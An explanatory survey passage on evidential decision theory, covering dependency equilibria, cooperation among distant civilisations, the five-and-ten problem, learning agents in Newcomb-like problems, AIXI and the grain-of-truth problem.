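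To definitely recommend cooperating, Spohn needs the distribution in which both players certainly cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so q is undefined. Like Jeffrey and Huttegger, he defines it as a limit, using a series of distributions that give every combination of choices some probability and approach certain cooperation. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 99%, and nearly all the remaining probability is on joint defection. Then q is close to 0, defecting is worth about 1, and these values stay roughly the same as the 99% rises towards 100%. Joint cooperation therefore qualifies as an equilibrium.

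However, one could approach certain cooperation by supposing that each player defects by accident 1% of the time, independently of the other. Then q is 0.99 and defecting is worth nearly 5. Spohn's definition requires only that at least one such series works, so it allows a player to believe that the other would defect if she did, but gives her no reason to believe it.

Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since Spohn shows that every Nash equilibrium is one. He considers an equilibrium most attractive if no other is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this picks out joint cooperation. But a distribution isn't more likely to be accurate because it would be good for both players, and some dependency equilibria are very bad for everyone. In one of Spohn's examples, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach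 and the other Stravinsky. They can be in equilibrium while certain that they will go to different concerts, because each then expects to be alone at either concert.

Spohn also has to explain how two choices can depend on each other when neither causes the other. He says that an act comes from the agent's "decision situation", meaning her beliefs, desires and view of the problem, and that the two players' situations may have a common cause. In his view, the players are free to break this connection and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. This coherently explains how a correlation could arise, but it faces the earlier difficulty. If a player knows her decision situation and what it will lead her to do, she may learn nothing more about the other player from her act.

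Spohn distinguishes his account from the simpler "mirror principle" that people in the same situation act in the same way. Under that principle, the players can only both cooperate or both defect, so cooperating looks better. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but objects that the argument offers no theory of what makes cooperating rational and applies only when the players' positions are alike.

The joint distribution also includes probabilities for the decider's own acts. Spohn had argued in 1977 that she cannot have such probabilities while choosing, and he avoids a contradiction by interpreting them as other people's beliefs about her. She needs only p and q to make her choice. But if both players set p and q to 5/7 and 2/7, the probability that each cooperates must be 1/2, which is the kind of excess information Jeffrey objected to.

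A later paper by Spohn and Radzvilas, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, extends the idea to "entangled belief systems" and considers how players might revise their beliefs until they reach a common equilibrium. This process could explain how two people come to share a distribution. But if the result depends on their starting probabilities, they still need a reason for those. A dependency equilibrium requires the players' beliefs and choices to fit together, and very different sets of beliefs can meet that requirement.

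### Cooperation with distant agents

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the same kind of equilibrium to a much larger group. The universe may contain a vast number of civilisations that can never affect one another, and some may have inhabitants who reason much as humans do but have different goals. If humans devote some of their resources to the others' goals, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. Everyone could then be better off without communication or an enforceable agreement.

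In Treutlein's model, each player is a civilisation whose type specifies its values and what it can do to promote each type's values. Each player knows its own type and has credences about the others'. The model also includes a joint distribution over all the players' actions, given their types. Treutlein interprets this distribution as a set of credences, since agents who randomised separately would act independently. He attributes the dependence between players to the similarity of their decision procedures and situations, and suggests one could call this a logical dependency or an abstract common cause. Spohn thought of such dependence as coming from earlier causal contact, which these players have not had.

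The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the players share an initial distribution over types and that this distribution is common knowledge. Treutlein is unsure how much of the idea holds without this assumption. He also mostly assumes that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the others, and that only a civilisation's type matters, not its identity. An equilibrium also requires the players to share beliefs about what each type does, which Treutlein calls too restrictive unless something produces those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or players simulating one another.

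Even with those shared beliefs, the model doesn't determine the correlation. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for some players, without making others worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. (A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players who are uncertain about one another's types.) To choose among these outcomes, he suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. This may be a natural point for distant agents to settle on independently, but it selects a compromise for agents whose choices already depend on one another, so it can't be used to establish that dependence.

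With many players, even a very weak correlation can be enough to make compromising worthwhile. Suppose there are a million other agents, half of whom share the decider's values. The decider gains 2 whenever an agent with other values compromises, and loses 1 whenever she or an agent who shares her values does. Suppose also that her compromising raises the probability that each other agent compromises by 1 in 10,000. She should then expect 50 more compromises from each half, for a gain of 100 and a loss of 50. Subtracting the 1 she loses by compromising herself leaves an expected net gain of 49.

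But suppose the increase is 1 in 10,000 for agents who share her values and only 0.4 in 10,000 for the rest. She gains 40, loses 50, and loses another 1 by compromising herself, so compromising is now bad news by 11. Agents with the same values may well also reason more like her. In this example, she needs to compare two tiny correlations with agents she can never observe, and no record of past agreement can help her.

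Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other agents are similar enough can be included in the credences about types. This keeps the model simple, but makes its results depend heavily on those credences. In one of his examples, each of two types divides its resources between its own goals and the other's, and the benefit grows with the square root of the resources spent. If each type thinks that half of the other agents belong to the other type, the best symmetrical compromise spends 50% on the other type's goals and raises expected utility by about 41%. If each thinks that only a quarter do, the figures fall to 10% and about 5%.

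### Voters and their own choices as evidence

People seem to treat their choices as signs of things those choices don't cause. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold circulating water before and after exercise. Some were told that people whose tolerance for the cold increases after exercise tend to live longer, and others were told this of people whose tolerance decreases. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction linked to a long life.

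The other experiment, with 315 undergraduates, was about voting. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, describes the design. Participants imagined supporting Party A in a fictional two-party state with 4 million supporters of each party and 4 million independents. One group read that the parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with more of its supporters voting would win. Quattrone and Tversky found that more participants said they would vote in the second case, although a single vote had the same causal effect in both.

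EDT could recommend voting on these grounds only if a participant's choice is better evidence about turnout in her own party than in the other one. If her voting raises the probability that each of the 4 million supporters of Party A votes by one percentage point, she should expect about 40,000 more votes for her side. If she should also expect 40,000 more votes for the other party, the expected margin does not change. A participant who thinks her decision reflects the weather or a general sense of civic duty has little reason to expect a difference between the parties.

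It is also unclear whether the participants reasoned as EDT requires. According to Wikisum, those who read that turnout would decide the election were more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. Some of them may have mistaken a sign of other supporters' choices for a cause of them, in which case they were applying something like CDT with false beliefs. It is also doubtful, according to Wikisum, that answers to a hypothetical survey predict what people do at real elections.

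*Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, which fits the idea that some people use their own choice to predict the other player's. But we can't learn any player's p and q by comparing cooperators with defectors. Suppose cooperators put the chance that the other player cooperates at 70%, and defectors put it at 30%. Each player may have formed an opinion of other people first and chosen accordingly, without thinking that a different choice would have been evidence about the other player. To learn p and q, an experimenter would have to ask each player for both probabilities before the player chose.

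## The five-and-ten problem: options the model gives probability zero

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who understands the other player's reasoning well enough can predict his choice, and her own choice then tells her nothing more about it. EDT has a different problem when a decider understands her own reasoning equally well. She can predict her own act, so her other options have probability zero, and EDT's formula leaves their expected values undefined.

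Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all that matters is how much money it gets. It obviously should take the $10. But the program has access to its own source code and can reason about that code as it reasons about the rest of the world. Suppose its model is detailed enough to settle that it will take the $5. Then P(takes $10) = 0, and

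P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

EDT can put a value on taking the $5 bill but not on taking the $10 bill, because the model gives taking the $10 probability zero. One convention, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) includes in its formal statement of EDT, is to ignore any act with probability zero. Under this convention, the program takes the $5, as its model predicted.

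The perfectly logical cook in Savage's kitchen was also missing a value in her calculation, but it was for the act that EDT did not recommend, whereas here it is for the better act. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic program in a deterministic world cannot avoid this gap. Such a program performs exactly one act, so a sufficiently accurate description gives every other act probability zero.

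People rarely have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She may think "I'd have to be blind!", but this strange prediction is harmless because she still takes the $10. It would do harm if she were about to take the $5 and made a strange prediction about taking the $10.

### A proof that sustains the worse choice

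Demski and Garrabrant show how this can happen to a program that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. The rest of the world is a second program that pays out whatever the first one takes.

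If the search is long enough, it succeeds, even though $5 is less than $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". The argument uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find.
2. The program finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
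3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

In formal logic S is true, because the program never takes the $10. But the program treats S as information about what it would get if it took the $10, and S is false when read that way. Thinking for longer does not expose the mistake. The program takes the $5 because the $10 looks worthless, and the $10 looks worthless only because the program takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

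Searching short proofs first helps in this simple case. The correct payoffs are very easy to prove, so a program that acts on the first proof that settles both payoffs takes the $10. But if the world pays the same amounts by a more complicated calculation, the correct proof becomes longer. A spurious proof can bypass that calculation, so the program may find the spurious proof first.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that avoids the trap. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the program looks for a proof that some act leads to it, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the $10 outcome. Suppose it could prove that it won't take the $5. It could then prove "if I take $5 I get $10", since the first half would be false, and it might take the $5 because of that proof. That would contradict what it had proved. So if arithmetic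 is consistent, the program cannot prove beforehand that it will reject the $5, which is why it takes the $10.

The method can still fail when it evaluates a different program. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the other program always chooses Low. One can then prove that this program does not choose Medium, and so can also prove that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. The method may therefore identify Medium as the best option. The method also needs outcomes to follow from acts with certainty. Handling uncertain outcomes would require calculating expected utilities conditional on acts, which Soares and Fallenstein say could bring back the problem of zero probabilities.

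### Acts that only an accident would produce

Hardware sometimes fails, so no program can be certain of its act, and even a small chance of failure makes every conditional probability defined. Soares and Fallenstein object that these probabilities may still include correlations irrelevant to the choice. They imagine an agent that will almost certainly perform a poor act, and will perform the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged it. If the agent supposes that it performs the best act, it should conclude that it is damaged and pay a large sum to have itself reset. EDT may therefore favour the poor act.

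Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into the Cosmic Ray Problem. A decider can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and in that case she will need a hospital check-up costing $1,000. Suppose this chance is one in a million and she is certain that she would otherwise take the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray must have hit her, so

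V($100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900

and V($1) = 1. EDT recommends the $1, and her prediction about herself is correct.

To get into this position, she must be almost certain that she won't decide on the $100. If she thought there was even a 1 in 100,000 chance that she would, taking the $100 would more likely be the result of a decision than of a ray, and EDT would recommend it. The threshold for EDT to recommend it is about 9 in a million, and most people have more doubt about themselves than that. But a decider who knows her credences, and knows that she follows EDT, can work out what she will decide. If she works out that she will decide on the $1, she has no reason to remain in any doubt about it.

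Evaluating her decision instead of her act doesn't solve the problem. Deciding to take the $100 isn't evidence of a cosmic ray, but she is certain she won't decide to take it, so that decision has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined.

### A distribution that predicts its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in an aside that EDT's formula doesn't specify how to construct a consistent set of initial beliefs. Let EDT(P, x) denote the act that EDT recommends to someone with probability distribution P and observations x. If the decider has beliefs about her own acts, P must assign probabilities to claims about EDT(P, x), but calculating EDT(P, x) requires already having P.

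This is a fixed-point problem. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged, as squaring returns 1 when given 1. Here one can start with a credence that the program will take the $10, work out what EDT recommends, and then ask what credence would be accurate for a program that follows the recommendation. Suppose the program knows that each bill is worth its face value, and leaves out acts with probability zero:

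| Initial credence in taking the $10 | EDT recommends | Accurate credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | $10 | 1 |
| 1 | $10 | 1 |

Both 0 and 1 are fixed points. Each gives a correct prediction, so requiring P to be consistent does not rule out the worse one. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same thing in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of EDT who is certain that she will one-box, or certain that she will two-box, does what she expects. They credit Spohn with observing that extreme priors can make such an agent do anything.

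Harmless slips would remove the worse fixed point. Suppose the program fails to carry out its decision 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to money. If it starts with a credence of 0.01 that it will take the $10, EDT still recommends the $10, and the accurate credence is 0.99, so 0.99 is the only fixed point. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, both fixed points remain because a slip is a sign of an expensive injury.

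Slips can also leave no fixed point. Suppose that in "Death in Damascus" Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller. If she is 99% likely to stay in Damascus, Aleppo is safer, but if EDT therefore sends her to Aleppo with the same 1% chance of a slip, Damascus becomes safer. Only a credence of one half avoids this reversal, because the cities are then equally safe, but that credence is accurate only if she chooses between them with something like a fair coin.

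Giving an act probability zero can be an advantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a share-trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the program a message asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program will pay. If the program receives the message and gives both acts some probability, paying means that there is no scandal and refusing means that there is one. EDT therefore recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

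If the program is certain that it will refuse, and ignores acts to which it gives probability zero, it refuses. Before any message arrives, the expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million for a program that would pay, and 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for one that would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case and object, following James Joyce, that a good result doesn't count in EDT's favor if someone else had to identify the best act and make the agent certain of it. This is a fair objection to choosing a fixed point by hand, and it applies equally to the program that takes the $10 because a programmer set its credence to 1.

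Treating conditional probabilities as primitive gives the missing options a value without any slips. By itself, however, this allows almost any value. The product rule says that

P(takes $10 and gets $0) = P(takes $10) × P(gets $0 | takes $10)

If P(takes $10) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the last factor is. A program could therefore satisfy the rule while being certain that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. To prevent this, we can require that when the program supposes it takes the $10, it keeps its knowledge of how the bills pay out and gives up its certainty about its own act. EDT then recommends the $10 in every row of the table. This requirement seems sensible, but it means choosing which of two certainties to give up, and people would usually make that choice by thinking about what causes what.

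### Uncertainty about one's own computation

The program might also avoid the problem by remaining uncertain about its act until it has finished choosing. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires the program to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory called logical induction, which drops this requirement.

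A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability can be thought of as the market price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The main condition is that no trader whose strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the inductor kept assigning a probability of 0.3 to each claim that some distant decimal digit of π is a 7, a trader could profit by betting against these claims. The probabilities therefore approach 0.1, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

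The theory also works for some statements about the inductor's own probabilities. Suppose a statement is true if and only if the inductor gives it a probability below one half on a certain day. For a series of such statements about later and later days, the probabilities approach one half, because a probability clearly above one half would make the statement false and one clearly below would make it true.

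In the five-and-ten problem, an inductor can give both acts a positive probability while the program is still deliberating, so EDT can calculate conditional probabilities without dividing by zero. Making those probabilities accurate is harder. Traders correct a price only if they can profit from doing so, and a bet on what the program gets if it takes the $10 is called off when it takes the $5. If the program always takes the $5, traders can never profit from correcting a wrong price for that bet. Demski and Garrabrant similarly warn that agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may still have the five-and-ten problem.

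*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction provides no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no useful estimates of how much computation such a reasoner needs for particular tasks. So a program can't use the theory to decide how long to compute before relying on its conditional probabilities.

### Random acts

The program could collect the missing evidence by occasionally acting at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. If it faces the same choice many times and picks a bill at random 1% of the time, it will sometimes take the $10 bill and learn that doing so gets it $10. They add that the program must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat the random rounds as a different kind of case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds. They suggest having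 the program do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Even unpredictable exploration can give misleading data. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores unpredictably applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft caused by a rare random draw may pay well, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or treats it as an anomaly, but the interviewer would not have hired a guard whose policy was to steal.

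*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example. A driverless car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Suppose careful days score 10 and aggressive days 7, counting both safety and travel time. The manufacturer then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers learn this and begin to cut the cars off, which reduces the score to 6. If cars known to be aggressive would still have scored 7, the random trial led to the wrong policy, although it correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a single day. EDT needs the probability of a good result given that the car normally drives carefully, and the trial can't provide that when other drivers respond to how the car normally drives.

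### Learning from one's own record

Bell and colleagues study an agent that has to learn from its own past choices in such situations. In their model, a reward can depend on the agent's policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts, as well as on the act it chooses. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each act, updates it after each reward, and chooses acts with high estimates more and more reliably while continuing to explore.

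They prove that if the policy of such a learner settles down, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Here this means that every act it uses is best given that the agent has that policy. Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this can cost. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. A full box is worth 10, and two-boxing always adds 5. So

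value of one-boxing = 10x

value of two-boxing = 10x + 5

average reward of the policy = x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But under every policy, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner can only settle on two-boxing, which earns 5.

Whether the agent's record supports two-boxing depends on how one reads it. Suppose the agent one-boxed 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 10% of the time for another 1,000. The average rewards would be:

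| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds | 9 | 14 |
| Second 1,000 rounds | 1 | 6 |
| All rounds | 8.2 | 6.8 |

One-boxing did better overall but worse in each period. This is the same reversal as in the HIV records, with the agent's own policy as the confounder. If the agent doesn't know which policy it has now, EDT can use the bottom row and recommend one-boxing. If it knows its policy, its choice in one round gives no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends two-boxing. The learners in the theorem end up like the agent that knows its policy, because their estimates come to reflect the policy they have settled on.

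The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary learning model covers that case. One-boxing is followed by a full box most of the time, so the learner's averages approach the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. The earlier *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms given Newcomb's problem arrived at the solution with the highest expected utility.

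A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. Bell and colleagues prove that the acts in its final policy need only have equal value, so any policy that always performs the same act qualifies. For example, the learner could one-box every time. In the five-and-ten problem, it could take the $5 every time and never test its mistaken estimate of the value of taking the $10.

Continued exploration doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent whose policy is always the same as its own. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If the agent chooses a with probability x, a is worth 2x and b is worth 1 − x. Choosing b every time is therefore ratifiable, though it earns only half as much as choosing a every time. An agent that starts with x well below 1/3 will tend to find b better and choose it more often.

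Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the rewards. In "Death in Damascus", that policy is to choose each city half the time. But one common type of learner never settles on it, because it always strongly favours the act with the higher estimated reward. If it stays in Damascus 90% of the time, it survives 10% of its days there and 90% of its days in Aleppo, so it eventually favours Aleppo, and later switches back for the same reason.

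A "softmax" learner can mix its acts more evenly. It chooses each act with a probability that rises with the act's estimated value, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which even this learner almost surely never settles on a policy as the temperature falls to zero. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time, but near that policy an act yields more reward if the agent chooses it slightly more often, so the agent moves away from the policy.

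Bell and colleagues also ran simulations. In one, dying in Aleppo was worth 5 instead of 0, so the ratifiable policy was to go there two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In another, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learner's policy did not appear to settle, though they could not prove that it never would.

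### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for learning that doesn't require an agent to know the value of the acts it rejects. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

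- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, always takes the $5 and estimates that it will get $5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" predicts a higher reward every time. The agent has to test this hypothesis, even if it has a proof that the $10 is worthless, and every test yields the predicted $10. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to $10 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, it must then get $10 on average, which means taking the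 $10 nearly every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also use a harder problem. Option a0 pays 1/2, while a1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a0 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will choose a0, it seems to know that a1 is worth 1 and so should choose a1. But a1 is then worth 0. No deterministic agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose a0 nearly every time and to estimate 1/2, because a0 always pays what the hypothesis recommending it predicts. EDT also favours a0 as long as both acts have positive probability, since choosing a1 means that the program did not choose a0, so a1 pays 0.

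The theory describes only what an agent learns in the limit, so it can't guide someone who faces a choice once. It also only loosely constrains how two such agents play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can converge to any correlated pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

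In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build on Bell and colleagues' work with an agent that compares whole policies. When it has no basis for assigning probabilities to several models, it judges a policy by its worst result under any of them. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, where one-boxing is the best policy. But it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it did not have to learn any of the probabilities.

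Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a different problem, in which one of two options usually gives a higher reward but may also carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When the risk was almost always present, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out nearly certain it was absent suffered such a loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. When the risk was almost always absent, the cautious agent did worse than a Bayesian agent with accurate initial beliefs. It typically ended up 39.6 points behind the best policy, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. The same caution could be a disadvantage in the five-and-ten problem, because if one of the agent's models allowed for the $10 bill being worthless, the agent would take the $5 and never learn whether the $10 bill was good.

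## AIXI and later universal agents: a prior over worlds that contain the agent

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with every environment that a computer program can simulate, whereas the agent in Aryal and colleagues' tests started with a few models from its programmers.

At each step, AIXI chooses an act and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that takes the history so far and the latest act, and gives each possible percept a probability. AIXI's initial weight for an environment ν is

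w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, and one whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about one in a billion. Ray Solomonoff had devised this kind of prior for predicting sequences of symbols. AIXI predicts percepts with a weighted average of all the environments' predictions. After each percept, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights. It chooses the acts with the highest expected future reward.

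This prior looks like an answer to where a decider's distribution comes from. Nobody has to choose variables, draw arrows or supply the billions of numbers that even a modest finite model may need. The prior already includes the link between light eggs and rotten ones, which the cook never thought of. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the true environment has a positive weight w, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, with a total error at most proportional to log(1/w), which here means the length of the environment's program. *The New AI* adds that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI's in every environment and better in one. This second guarantee turned out to be weak, because every policy has the same property when the class contains all computable environments, as Jan Leike and Hutter proved in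 2015.

No computer can run AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues note that it isn't even limit-computable, which means no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to converge on its choices. One could still defend AIXI as a standard, as Savage defended his postulates. Its prior also leaves out the agent, which is harder to defend. Each environment in the prior takes the act as an input and assigns it no probability, so the act can't be evidence about which environment is the true one.

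In the smoking lesion problem, suppose AIXI gives weights 0.2 and 0.8 to two environments, one with the lesion and one without. Its chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% whether or not it smokes, so it smokes, as CDT recommends. Neither environment represents the fact that people with the lesion smoke more often. But AIXI's full prior also contains environments in which smoking itself raises the chance of cancer from 12% to 47%. If its observations fit both accounts, its choice depends on which has the shorter program.

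### Acts as evidence over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, put the agent back into the model. They add a hidden state s, which contains facts about the agent that it can't observe. Writing h for the history before each step, the model μ gives a sequence of acts a and percepts e the probability

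μ(s) × product over steps of μ(a | s, h) × μ(e | s, h, a)

AIXI has no counterpart to μ(a | s, h), the probability of the agent's own act. Everitt and colleagues require this probability to be positive for every act, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on acts it was sure to reject.

They then define three rules, which differ in how they predict the next percept:

| Rule | Probability of the next percept |
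|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | μ(e \| h, a, and the policy's later acts) |
| Causal | sum over s of μ(s \| h) × μ(e \| s, h, a) |

All three rules use past acts as evidence about the hidden state. The action-evidential rule also uses the act under consideration, and the policy-evidential rule uses that act and everything the agent plans to do afterwards.

The rules part in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can pay 4 to see a doctor, who removes the parasite. Otherwise an infected agent falls ill, which costs 10. It may also meet a kitten, and petting the kitten is worth 1. Among 1,000 agents that don't see the doctor, the model implies these numbers:

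| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meets no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meets a kitten and pets it | 80 | 100 |
| Meets a kitten and doesn't pet it | 20 | 400 |

Under either evidential rule, an agent that meets a kitten won't pet it. Of the agents that meet one, 20 of the 420 that don't pet it are infected, compared with 80 of the 180 that do, so not petting is worth −0.48 and petting is worth −3.44. The action-evidential agent doesn't use its later choice about petting as evidence when it decides whether to see the doctor. It expects to meet no kitten and fall ill with probability 0.4, so it values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.3 and pays the 4 instead. The causal agent would pet the kitten, so it values skipping the doctor at −4.4 and also pays. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping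 the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

That −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the formal model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still has to make a second choice, which has no effect, and it picks each option half the time. When the policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole plan, it therefore discards 200 of the 400 infected agents in the first row because they made the other choice, which leaves 220 infected agents out of 620. Without this second choice, 420 of 820 agents would be infected. Staying away would then be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

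Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might lower its own estimate of the chance of rain by planning improbable acts for rainy days. They answer that the agent usually wouldn't carry out such a plan, because some other act would be better once it rained. That answer doesn't help when the later acts are equally good. If ill agents made one of the meaningless choices 99% of the time, a plan to make the other one would leave only 4 of the 400 ill agents in the calculation, and staying away from the doctor would be worth about −0.6.

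The policy-evidential rule also needs a finite time horizon. If the agent thinks it has a 90% chance of acting as planned at each step, the chance that it follows the plan for 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. Over an infinite future the chance is zero, so probabilities conditional on the plan are undefined. An infinite plan can have positive probability if, for instance, the prior gives weight to a world where the agent follows that plan forever. But with two acts and no percepts, a plan is an infinite sequence of choices. There are uncountably many such sequences, and at most countably many can have positive probability, so the agent can't compare them all. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a fixed lifetime.

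They also take μ as given and accurate, and they admit that their agents don't fully model themselves. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, the two choices must match, but a causal graph of this kind omits the connection because it is logical, not causal. Someone also has to decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state. This decision can change the causal rule's advice, but it doesn't affect the evidential rules' advice as long as the probabilities of acts and percepts stay the same. This counts in favour of the evidential rules, though they still need someone to supply those probabilities.

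### The grain of truth

A universal prior could supply μ if its hypotheses were worlds that contain the agent. But such worlds may be too complex for the prior to include. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent can learn that it lives in a certain world only if its prior gives some weight to that world or to something that predicts the same events. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an endlessly repeated game have a grain of truth about one another's strategies, and each acts optimally on her beliefs, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium.

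*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on a list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The list also includes a strategy with no set round, which starts defecting only after the other player does. A player who expects her opponent to start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. Whatever she believes about which listed strategy she faces, her best reply is on the list. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

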